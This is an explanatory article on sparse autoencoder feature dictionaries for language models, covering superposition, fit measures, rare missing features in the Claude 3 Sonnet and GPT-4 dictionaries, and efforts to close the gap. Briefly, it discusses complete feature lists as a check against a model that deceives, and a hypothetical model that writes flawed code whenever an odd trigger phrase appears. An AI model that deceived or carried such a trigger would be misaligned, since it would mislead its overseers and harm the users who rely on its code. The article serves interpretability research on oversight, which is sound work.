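# Incompleteness of learned feature dictionaries: what they leave unexplained in language models

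## What a feature dictionary is and how its fit is measured

A feature dictionary is a long list of directions learned by a small neural network. Researchers break up a language model's internal numbers into these directions so that people can read what the model represents. Dictionaries belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all trained them on their own models, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a suite for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. No dictionary so far accounts for everything in its model, and how much is missing depends a good deal on what one counts.

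### Activations, features and superposition

Most language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every token that could come next. A transformer has a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called an activation. Most dictionaries work on the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream has 512 numbers per token in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open models.

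These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron (one coordinate of a hidden layer) in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features in directions, which are fixed mixtures of many coordinates. A feature here is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents. The standard example, repeated in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

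The linear representation hypothesis extends this picture to the whole activation. It holds that an activation $x$ is approximately a weighted sum

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is the strength with which that feature is present. The features can be as complicated a function of the text as one likes. Only the last step, from features to vector, has to be linear.

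The hypothesis that all features are directions may well be only partly true. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, point to circular representations in the models Mistral and Llama and, in small recurrent networks, to "onion-like" features that no linear subspace contains. Both findings are consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which only some features are directions. The difference matters for a dictionary because a list of straight directions can only approximate a curve with a number of short pieces.

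The superposition hypothesis is the separate idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model clearly represents more than 512 things.

A shop with two doors could use a single needle gauge to show which one is open. The needle swings right when the front door opens and left when the back door opens. Customers are few, so the doors are rarely open together, and one needle is usually enough. When both doors are open, the pulls cancel, the needle stays in the middle, and the shopkeeper wrongly concludes that both are shut.

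In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate exactly how well the same arrangement works. Suppose each door is open a fraction $p$ of the time, independently of the other. The shopkeeper's rule (right means front, left means back) is wrong only when both doors are open, which has probability $p^2$. It recovers a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance in each door's state, which is 99% when $p$ is 0.01 and zero when $p$ is 0.5. The rule is nonlinear because it treats left and right separately. The best linear reading of the needle recovers exactly half the variance, however rarely the doors are open. Superposition therefore needs rare features and a nonlinear step to clean up the interference.

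Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such codes, at least in tiny networks that pass five features through two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. It stored more of them, along overlapping directions, when the features were rare. They expected training to strongly favor the same overlap in large language models, because these models store information about people whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens.

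### The sparse autoencoder

Undoing superposition means recovering a long list of feature strengths from a shorter list of activation numbers. In general that has no unique answer. It becomes feasible when nearly all of the long list is zero, and the standard tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), relies on this. An SAE is a small network with two parts, here in the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*. The encoder turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into $M$ coefficients, with $M$ much larger than $n$:

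$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The decoder adds up dictionary directions in those proportions to give a reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The dictionary is the set of directions $d_i$, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each of the $M$ units is a latent, and $M$ is the dictionary's width. Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that each one matches something the model represents, though it may not. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons.

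Training adjusts the weights over a very large sample of activations to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises reconstructions that use many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Training does not specify what any latent should mean. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is active and writes a description of it.

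In the early dictionaries, $\sigma$ was the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $S$ was the L1 norm, the sum of the coefficients. The L1 norm is a crude penalty because it depends on the size of a coefficient as well as its presence. If one feature is active with strength 5 and the SAE has found its direction perfectly, training minimises $(5-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which has its minimum at $f = 5 - \lambda/2$. The reconstruction is therefore too small even though the dictionary has the right entry.

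Ideally, training would penalise the number of active latents. That number, averaged over tokens, is the dictionary's L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, gives a typical L0 of 20 to 200, in dictionaries with thousands to millions of latents. But the number of active latents changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient for training.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the problem with the TopK activation function, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. This removes the penalty term from the loss and fixes L0 at $k$ for every token, whether it is a comma or part of a key step in a proof.

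JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. It sets coefficients below the threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so a dictionary can use more latents on some tokens than on others. The loss directly penalises the number of active latents, $\lambda\|f(x)\|_0$. A small change to a threshold usually has no effect on a given token, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use activations close to the threshold to estimate how the average loss would change.

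For a given dictionary width and training method, a description that uses fewer latents is still generally less faithful.

### Measures of fit

The reconstruction error is the vector $x - \hat{x}$, whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. To turn it into a score, researchers compare its average squared length with how much the activations vary in the first place. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) writes the fraction of variance explained as

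$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2 - \|\mathbb{E}\,x\|_2^2}.$$

The denominator is the total variance, which is also the error of a dictionary that outputs the mean activation for every token. A score of 0 means the dictionary does no better than this baseline, and a score of 1 means it reconstructs the activations perfectly.

Suppose an activation is $(3, 4, 0)$, its reconstruction is $(3, 3, 0)$ and the mean activation is zero. The error is $(0, 1, 0)$, with squared length 1, and the activation's squared distance from the mean is $9 + 16 = 25$. The reconstruction therefore leaves $1/25$, or 4%, unexplained and explains 96%. If the mean were $(2, 4, 0)$ instead, the activation would be at squared distance 1 from it, and the same reconstruction would leave 100% unexplained. In practice, researchers average the squared error and the squared distance from the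 mean over many tokens before dividing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about two million tokens in all.

Loss recovered is a measure of behaviour instead of geometry. The experimenter runs the model up to the chosen layer, puts the reconstruction in place of the activation, lets the later layers carry on, and records how well the model now predicts the next token. Prediction loss (cross-entropy) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The score is

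$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}},$$

where $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $L_{\text{rec}}$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with the activation set to zero. For the dictionary they studied most closely, Bricken and colleagues reported 79%. Both measures remain in use: *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports variance explained and loss recovered side by side.

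The weakness of loss recovered is its baseline. Gao and colleagues objected that setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a very poor reconstruction scores well. For example, if a hypothetical model has a loss of 2.0 when intact, 12.0 with the residual stream set to zero and 2.5 with the reconstruction, the dictionary recovers 95% of the loss. But the 0.5 increase in loss makes the model as uncertain as if it had 65% more equally likely tokens to choose from.

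Researchers have addressed this problem in several ways. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report the plain rise in loss. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, prefer to substitute the mean activation instead of zero. Gao and colleagues estimate how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the one using the reconstruction. These choices are sensible, but percentages calculated from different baselines cannot be compared.

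### Why a small unexplained share can matter

If a neuron in the next layer becomes active only when the second number exceeds 3.5, the earlier activation $(3, 4, 0)$ turns it on, but the reconstruction does not, even though it explains 96% of the variance. Everything that depends on that neuron then changes. Squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, and later layers may weight it differently.

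A dictionary can also explain a good deal of variance that matters little to the model's output. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents to cover the area around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's outputs used two. When Braun and colleagues replaced the model's values along that direction with values from other text, at any position after the first token, the output barely changed.

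Averaging also hides rare features. Suppose a feature adds a vector of squared length 25 to one token in a million, in a model whose activations have a total variance of 25. A dictionary that misses the feature loses about one millionth of its score. Loss recovered is also an average over tokens, so it hides rare features too. This is a problem for safety work, where the most concerning behaviour may be rare.

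Some of the error may be harmless noise. Gao and colleagues suggested unstructured noise as one reason their fitted error curves level off above zero as dictionaries grow. But the size of the error does not show whether it is noise, so it would be rash to assume that it is.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is intelligible. An infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could give every possible activation its own entry, which would make reconstruction perfect without explaining anything. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as a necessary but not sufficient test of an SAE.

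### The hope of a complete list

The goal of listing all of a model's features came before the dictionaries. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and they thought that enumerating all of its features would be a powerful tool for this. Testing can only sample a model's behavior, but a complete list would let a checker make claims about all of the model's parts, including claims about problems nobody had thought to test for.

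They did not expect that finding no "deception" entry on the list would be enough. A model that represents the world also has to represent bad behaviour, for example to understand a crime novel. The useful claim would be that such features play no part in particular circuits, the chains of computation that produce the model's output. So even the original plan needed both the list and an account of how its entries interact.

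One way to get such a list would be to build networks without superposition and read the features directly from their neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried this but gave up, because a neuron can lower the loss by responding to unrelated cases even without superposition. For example, suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally common cases, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one case, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

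The remaining route was to take an ordinary model and find the directions afterwards. Two groups published dictionaries of this kind within weeks of each other in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of the two Pythia models. They had a language model describe each latent and then predict its activity from the description. Latents scored well above single coordinates and above the components that older statistical methods find, though the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. In their conclusion, they call the ambition "enumerative safety", which means using a complete list of a model's features as a guarantee against dangerous behaviour.

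Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer. They conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which a dictionary of unlimited width would return, and that narrower dictionaries return a coarser version of roughly the same set. For example, one of their dictionaries had a single latent for base64 text (binary data written in ordinary characters), while a wider one had three. They called how much of the layer their latents explained "the question we're least able to answer". They thought the question could be about the fraction of the loss explained, the share of the model's behaviour, or the share of the true features, if such a set exists.

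### Dispositions, and three things a method could cover

The safety question concerns what a model would do, including in situations that have not come up. Philosophers call this a disposition. A glass sitting in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. For a language model, a disposition is a regular way of responding to some range of contexts, where the context is everything the model has been given before the token it is about to produce. One disposition is answering in French when the user writes in French. Another could be writing sound code for every request except those that contain one odd phrase.

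A method for reading a model can fail to capture all of the model's dispositions in three places. One is the activations, where the total to be explained is at least well defined, as the variance at a chosen layer over a chosen body of text. Variance explained is the share of that total that the method accounts for.

Explaining a model also requires explaining the computation that links its activations. Even perfect dictionaries for two neighbouring layers would not show which latents in the earlier layer produced which in the later one. To cover this step, researchers train approximations of the model's components, such as transcoders, which imitate a component's input-output behaviour using sparse latents. Substituting these for the original components gives a replacement model, a copy whose steps people can trace. The natural total to measure against is then the influence that flows from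 input to output, and the uncovered part is whatever flows through the approximation's errors.

An SAE learns from activations produced by a sample of text, and every score above is an average over such a sample. If an unusual phrase never appears in the sampled text, the SAE can't learn a latent for it, and the scores won't reflect the gap. Early on, Elhage and colleagues doubted that understanding a model piecemeal, on narrow kinds of text, would support claims about safety, because those claims need explanations that hold across the full range of inputs and beyond it.

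Success in one of these places does not imply success in the others. A tester who only sends prompts and reads the replies covers some contexts but no activations. A dictionary can explain nearly all the variance on ordinary web text and still leave the computation untraced. Shi and colleagues make a related complaint that the published figures for what dictionaries miss measure different things. Some are shares of variance, some are shares of weighted paths through a circuit, and some are shares of prompts whose explanation the researchers judged satisfying. A 10% gap in variance cannot be converted into a gap in either of the other two measures.

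## Rare features missing from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

By early 2024 dictionaries had worked on small models, but nobody had shown that they would work on a large commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. The SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty. The team trained them on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features.

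| Dictionary | Width | Dead latents | Live latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

The researchers counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of ten million tokens. The 34M dictionary was eight times as wide as the 4M one but had only about four times as many live latents. A few of the dead latents may have represented real but very rare features. A latent for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90% chance of staying inactive over a ten-million-token sample. But Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, so they seem to have regarded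 most of them as wasted capacity.

Many of the live latents matched specific concepts. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this latent's activation at ten times its usual maximum, Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

### Which concepts had a latent

Templeton and colleagues estimated how much was missing by taking concepts that people can list in advance and looking for a latent for each. They gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each one responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. For Feynman, an explanation about "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely count, and one that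 mentioned only mid-20th-century physicists would not.

Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs when asked, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34M dictionary. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because they checked only the five most active latents on the token and may have missed some that ranked lower. But a borough passed the test if its latent responded to a single phrase, which is weak evidence that the latent responds reliably elsewhere.

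Frequency explained much of the pattern, since chemical elements often mentioned in text almost always had latents and rarely mentioned ones did not. Templeton and colleagues extended the comparison to four families of 100 to 200 concepts each (elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). They chose names with one main meaning and estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

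In all four families, wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the 34M dictionary, this is a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. Rescaling frequency by the number of live latents made the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincide.

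Templeton and colleagues speculated that this regularity comes from Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. Suppose the $r$th most common feature occurs with frequency $c/r$ for some constant $c$, and a dictionary with $N$ live latents learns the $N$ most common features. The rarest feature it learns then has frequency $c/N$, so a dictionary with ten times as many live latents would learn features down to one tenth of that frequency.

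If the pattern continues, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens. That is a large extrapolation, to about 80 times as many live latents as the largest dictionary had. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. If each feature must appear in the training data some fixed number of times, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute then grows with the square of the number of latents, so going from 12 million to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much.

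Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full list of features, even for the one layer they studied. They expected that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model.

### Olah's estimate

Chris Olah, a co-author of the study, published a rough estimate of the shortfall in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in July 2024. The team compares these notes to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

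Olah estimated how many features the model has, starting from 13 million, slightly more than the study's count of live latents. These included features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which streets intersect. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred undiscovered features for every neighbourhood. Applying that ratio to the whole dictionary gives at least 1.3 billion features, and Olah thought there were probably more.

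The San Francisco example is weak evidence about the whole dictionary, because a latent for a neighbourhood may well have a hundred more specific concepts under it, but a latent for a closing bracket in Python probably doesn't. But Olah also gave a second example, that Claude could say who Chris Olah was when Anthropic was clearly a long way from finding a "Chris Olah" latent.

Olah also suggested that memorised text may have features of its own. Bricken and colleagues had found chains of latents in their small model, where one latent makes certain tokens more likely and those tokens activate the next latent. A large model could store a memorised passage in a similar way. These features would be active almost only on that passage, and there could be a huge number of them.

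Olah described features too rare to find as a kind of "dark matter", because researchers can observe their influence but can't observe them directly. He thought these features might be the vast majority of all features, although less important because they are uncommon. Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" for unexplained variance, which is a different quantity.

### Share of features and share of occurrences

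Whether a dictionary like this covers most of a model depends on whether one counts features or their occurrences. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a billion features, that the frequency of a feature falls as one over its rank, and that a dictionary has a perfect latent for each of the 10 million most common. The dictionary covers 1% of the features. Its share of all the occurrences of features is

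$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{10^7} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{10^9} 1/r} \approx \frac{\ln(10^7) + 0.577}{\ln(10^9) + 0.577} \approx \frac{16.7}{21.3} \approx 78\%.$$

The same formula gives the shares for other widths:

| Latents | Share of features | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 68% |
| 10 million | 1% | 78% |
| 100 million | 10% | 89% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% |

There is a 78% chance that the dictionary has a latent for a feature picked at random from those active in ordinary text, and this is the more useful figure for understanding typical behaviour. The chance is 1% for a feature picked at random from all the model's features. Someone who hopes to show that none of those features leads to deception needs this second figure to be close to 100%.

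Even for ordinary text, 78% is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the most common feature is active on every token, and features occur independently of each other. An average token then has 21.3 active features, of which the dictionary lacks 4.6. The chance that a token has no missing features at all is

$$\prod_{r=10^7+1}^{10^9}\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right) = \frac{10^7}{10^9} = 1\%.$$

So 99% of tokens would involve at least one feature that the dictionary lacks.

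These results depend heavily on how quickly frequency falls with rank. If it fell as one over the square root of the rank, the same 10 million latents would cover only about 10% of occurrences.

It also isn't safe to treat rare features as unimportant. If a hypothetical service processed a trillion tokens a day, a feature active once in a billion tokens would come up about a thousand times a day.

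### Whether every fact needs its own latent

Olah's estimate assumes that each coffee shop and street corner has its own feature, but a model could represent many of these things as combinations of more common features. Templeton and colleagues gave the example of New York City, which a model could represent with one feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state. That pair would also fit Buffalo, but a few more features would distinguish the two cities. A thousand features can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples.

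Street intersections are probably the weakest part of Olah's case. A model could represent a corner by activating the features for both streets, and its weights could store the fact that they cross and turn that pair of features into an answer. The corner would then not need its own direction. A city has far more pairs of streets than streets, so counting every corner as a missing feature could greatly inflate the estimate.

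Templeton and colleagues' frequency results offer some support for Olah, since wider dictionaries had latents for progressively rarer animals and elements. But an SAE can also learn a latent for a combination of features that the model doesn't treat as a unit. Suppose two perpendicular features are both active with strength 1. Two separate latents have an L1 penalty of 2, while a single latent pointing along their sum has a penalty of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If the pair occurs together often enough, training favours the single latent. So a new latent in a wider dictionary doesn't prove that the narrower one missed a separate feature of the model, and researchers disagree about whether a model even has a fixed number of features.

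In the same issue of the updates, Turner, Jermyn and Batson at Anthropic measured how reliably a latent is active when its concept is present. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant each of four concepts was to 160,000 snippets of text, and found some direct evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic. They were unsure whether this explained every case in which a latent was inactive even though its concept was present. Rarity can also make it hard to check a latent that has already been found. The snippets came to about 20 million tokens, but too few of them concerned the Golden Gate Bridge for the researchers to test its latent.

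Memorised text may not need entirely separate circuits either. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced the circuits that models use for memorised wrong answers and for general reasoning. The reasoning circuits overlapped substantially with the memorisation circuits and appeared to be subsets of them. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) suggests that a small circuit triggers recitation, while the text is stored widely across the model. If so, the trigger might look like one of Olah's rare features, but the stored text would not. Neither study counted features, so any estimate of the number of memorisation features is still a guess.

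When a model does use a combination, the reconstruction can still contain the information even though no single latent corresponds to it. But the person reading the latents then has to recognise that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together mean New York City.

### Dictionaries for one domain

One way to avoid the compute needed for a billion latents is to look for rare features in one subject at a time. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) use a small sample of text on the subject to retrieve similar passages from a large general corpus, then continue training an existing general dictionary on those passages. Concepts that are rare in general text become common in the new training data, so the dictionary can learn them without more latents.

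For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens from research papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of web text. They used these to adapt a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's small open model Gemma-2b. At a given L0, the adapted dictionary preserved the model's predictions on physics text better than one given the same extra training on general text. Retrieval by meaning worked better than by keyword, especially on physics questions in a different format from the papers.

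To check for rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most and counted how many of the rarer tokens in physics papers appeared on any list. The specialised dictionary's lists included considerably more of them. This is only a rough measure, since a latent can promote the word "boson" without representing much physics.

Even within physics, ordinary training favours the more common concepts because it minimises the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues also tried a "tilted" loss,

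$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $t$ controls how much the worst examples count. With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. The tilted loss is 3.67 at $t = 1$ and 4.86 at $t = 10$, and it approaches 5 as $t$ grows. In a small test with 64 latents, tilting lowered the largest errors at the cost of a slightly higher average error. In the physics dictionaries it increased the share of latents' favoured tokens that were rare, and it made written explanations of the latents more accurate.

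Muhamed and colleagues ran a practical test on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. They removed the latents most responsible for this and measured accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations of gender and profession. They tested both a general dictionary and a specialised one, adapted using 8 million tokens retrieved using five example biographies. They repeated the test after cutting the general dictionary to an eighth of its width. In each case, they also tried retraining the classifier on the original biased data after removing the latents.

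| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, one eighth of the width | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, one eighth of the width | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Without removal, accuracy was 24.4%, while a classifier trained on balanced data reached 91.9%. At full width, the specialised dictionary's 12.5-point advantage almost disappeared after retraining. The advantage remained large for the narrow dictionaries, where the general version was missing much more. On this task, the specialised dictionary had 908 active latents, compared with 602 for the general one.

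However, gender and profession are common concepts, so the test doesn't show that the method could find anything as obscure as a coffee shop. The researchers also used labelled, balanced examples to choose which latents to remove, and in many real cases those labels wouldn't exist. A more basic limitation, which Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge in part, is that the method depends on the initial sample, so someone has to know what subject to look for. A complete list was originally appealing because it would include problems nobody had thought of.

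Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the general dictionary unchanged, train a second, small one on its reconstruction error in a single domain, and add the two outputs. In the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, 1,024 extra latents raised the variance explained on chemistry text from 57.1% to 71.6%, and on Russian text from 45.5% to 72.5%. Variance explained on general text stayed at about 72%. Retraining the whole dictionary on chemistry raised the chemistry figure to 83.7% but reduced the general one to 44.8%.

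Some of the new latents had no close counterpart in the original dictionary. For a latent about oxygen in chemistry, the nearest existing ones concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. Before the extra training, the general dictionary explained only 34.8% of the variance on Japanese text, a very large gap that its respectable average on mostly English text had hidden. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses medical text to make a similar case for specialised dictionaries.

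### Learning rare features from less data

Olah left open whether dictionary learning could become orders of magnitude more efficient. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, identify one reason it is slow. Training averages its updates over many inputs, so a latent that is active a fraction $\rho$ of the time gets updates proportional to $\rho$. If the activation frequencies of $K$ latents follow Zipf's law, plain gradient descent takes at least $K$ times as long to correct the slowest direction as the fastest. With Adam, the optimiser most SAEs use, the ratio is still at least $\sqrt{K}$ in their simplified analysis, or about 3,200 for 10 million latents.

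Their method, BeFOND, rescales the updates to compensate for rarity. Under idealised conditions, this gives common and rare features the same learning rate. In synthetic data with known features, it detected the rarest quarter better than the other methods they tried. They also trained a dictionary of 524,288 latents on Google's Gemma-2-2B and tested how well single latents could detect concepts across 113 classification tasks. It matched Google's own dictionary, which was trained on 8 billion tokens, after about 6 million tokens. After 50 million, it was slightly more accurate (78.9% compared with 77.35%). BeFOND takes more computation per token because it works out the active latents in repeated steps instead of one pass.

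A thousandfold reduction in data is the kind of improvement Olah had in mind, but these tasks don't show that it extends to the rarest features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 50 million tokens, so an SAE would still need far more text, or text chosen to include the concept, to learn it.

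## The reconstruction error in GPT-4 and Gemma 2

Each rare feature missing from a dictionary adds almost nothing to its average error, but a very large number of them could add a lot. If the error consisted only of missing features, wider dictionaries would keep reducing it until nothing was left. OpenAI researchers tested this by training wider and wider dictionaries on GPT-4, while Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the error itself, mostly in Google's open Gemma 2 models. Both groups found that part of the error barely changed with width.

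### Error and width in GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-4's residual stream, at a layer five sixths of the way through the model. They trained the widest, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its latents were dead, compared with 65% in the widest Sonnet dictionary, so it had more live latents (about 15 million, compared with 12 million) at half the width. Most of the reduction in dead latents came from two changes to training. They initialized each latent to detect the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction, and they added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones left.

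Gao and colleagues also trained a series of narrower dictionaries until their error stopped falling, and fitted a formula for the fraction of variance unexplained. With $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active on each token, the formula is roughly

$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The part containing $n$ shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The rest, $0.27\,k^{-0.085}$, stays the same at any width. The formula gives these values:

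| Width | Unexplained, 32 active latents | Unexplained, 128 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 1,048,576 | 36% | 28% |
| 16,777,216 | 30% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

The 16-million row is a small extrapolation. The team lacked the compute to train its widest dictionary to convergence, so it left that dictionary out of the series. Even the part of the error that shrinks does so slowly. With 32 active latents, halving that part takes a dictionary with about 70 times as many latents.

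The constant term improved the fit substantially, which surprised the researchers. They had expected the error to approach zero, because a dictionary of unlimited width can reconstruct every activation perfectly.

Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones are extremely hard to compress into a sparse code. To measure how hard, they trained dictionaries on random noise with 768 dimensions, as in the small open model GPT-2. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2's real activations. Ten times as many latents therefore removed about 9% of the error on noise and 45% of the error on real activations. Halving the error on noise would take roughly 30 million times as many latents, so no experiment could distinguish that error from a constant.

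So the constant term is probably a component of the error that shrinks too slowly to notice. Noise and curved features are two candidates, and the fitted formula doesn't distinguish between them.

Reconstruction also gets harder as models grow. Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, keeping the number of active latents fixed. Larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries widened.

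### The loss in units of training compute

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstruction of them, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same rise in loss gives a loss-recovered score of 98.2%, because that score uses a lenient baseline in which the activations are set to zero.

Loss falls slowly with compute, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. For example, if loss were proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher. The 10% figure therefore does not mean that the dictionary lost 90% of GPT-4's capabilities. Still, few people would accept an explanation of a frontier model that reduced its performance to that of a much older model.

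The figure may also overstate how well the dictionary works, because Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens. They thought these might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They also found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are active by then.

A person who reads the dictionary gets less information than the reconstruction contains, because they have only a description of each latent and not its exact values. Gao and colleagues measured this further loss in GPT-2. They described each latent by a simple pattern of tokens, predicted its values from that pattern, and built the reconstruction from the predictions. The result accounted for more of GPT-2's performance than pairs of neighbouring tokens do, which is a weak baseline. However, token patterns are very crude descriptions, and better ones would presumably account for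 more.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues asked whether a simple method could find structure in the error. They used public dictionaries from Gemma Scope, which Google trained on Gemma 2, and from Llama Scope, which covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations.

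They then looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation:

$$B^* = \arg\min_B \; \mathbb{E}\,\|Bx - (x - \hat{x})\|_2^2.$$

They fitted it on 150,000 activations and tested it on the others. The prediction $B^*x$ is the linear error, and the rest of the error is the nonlinear error.

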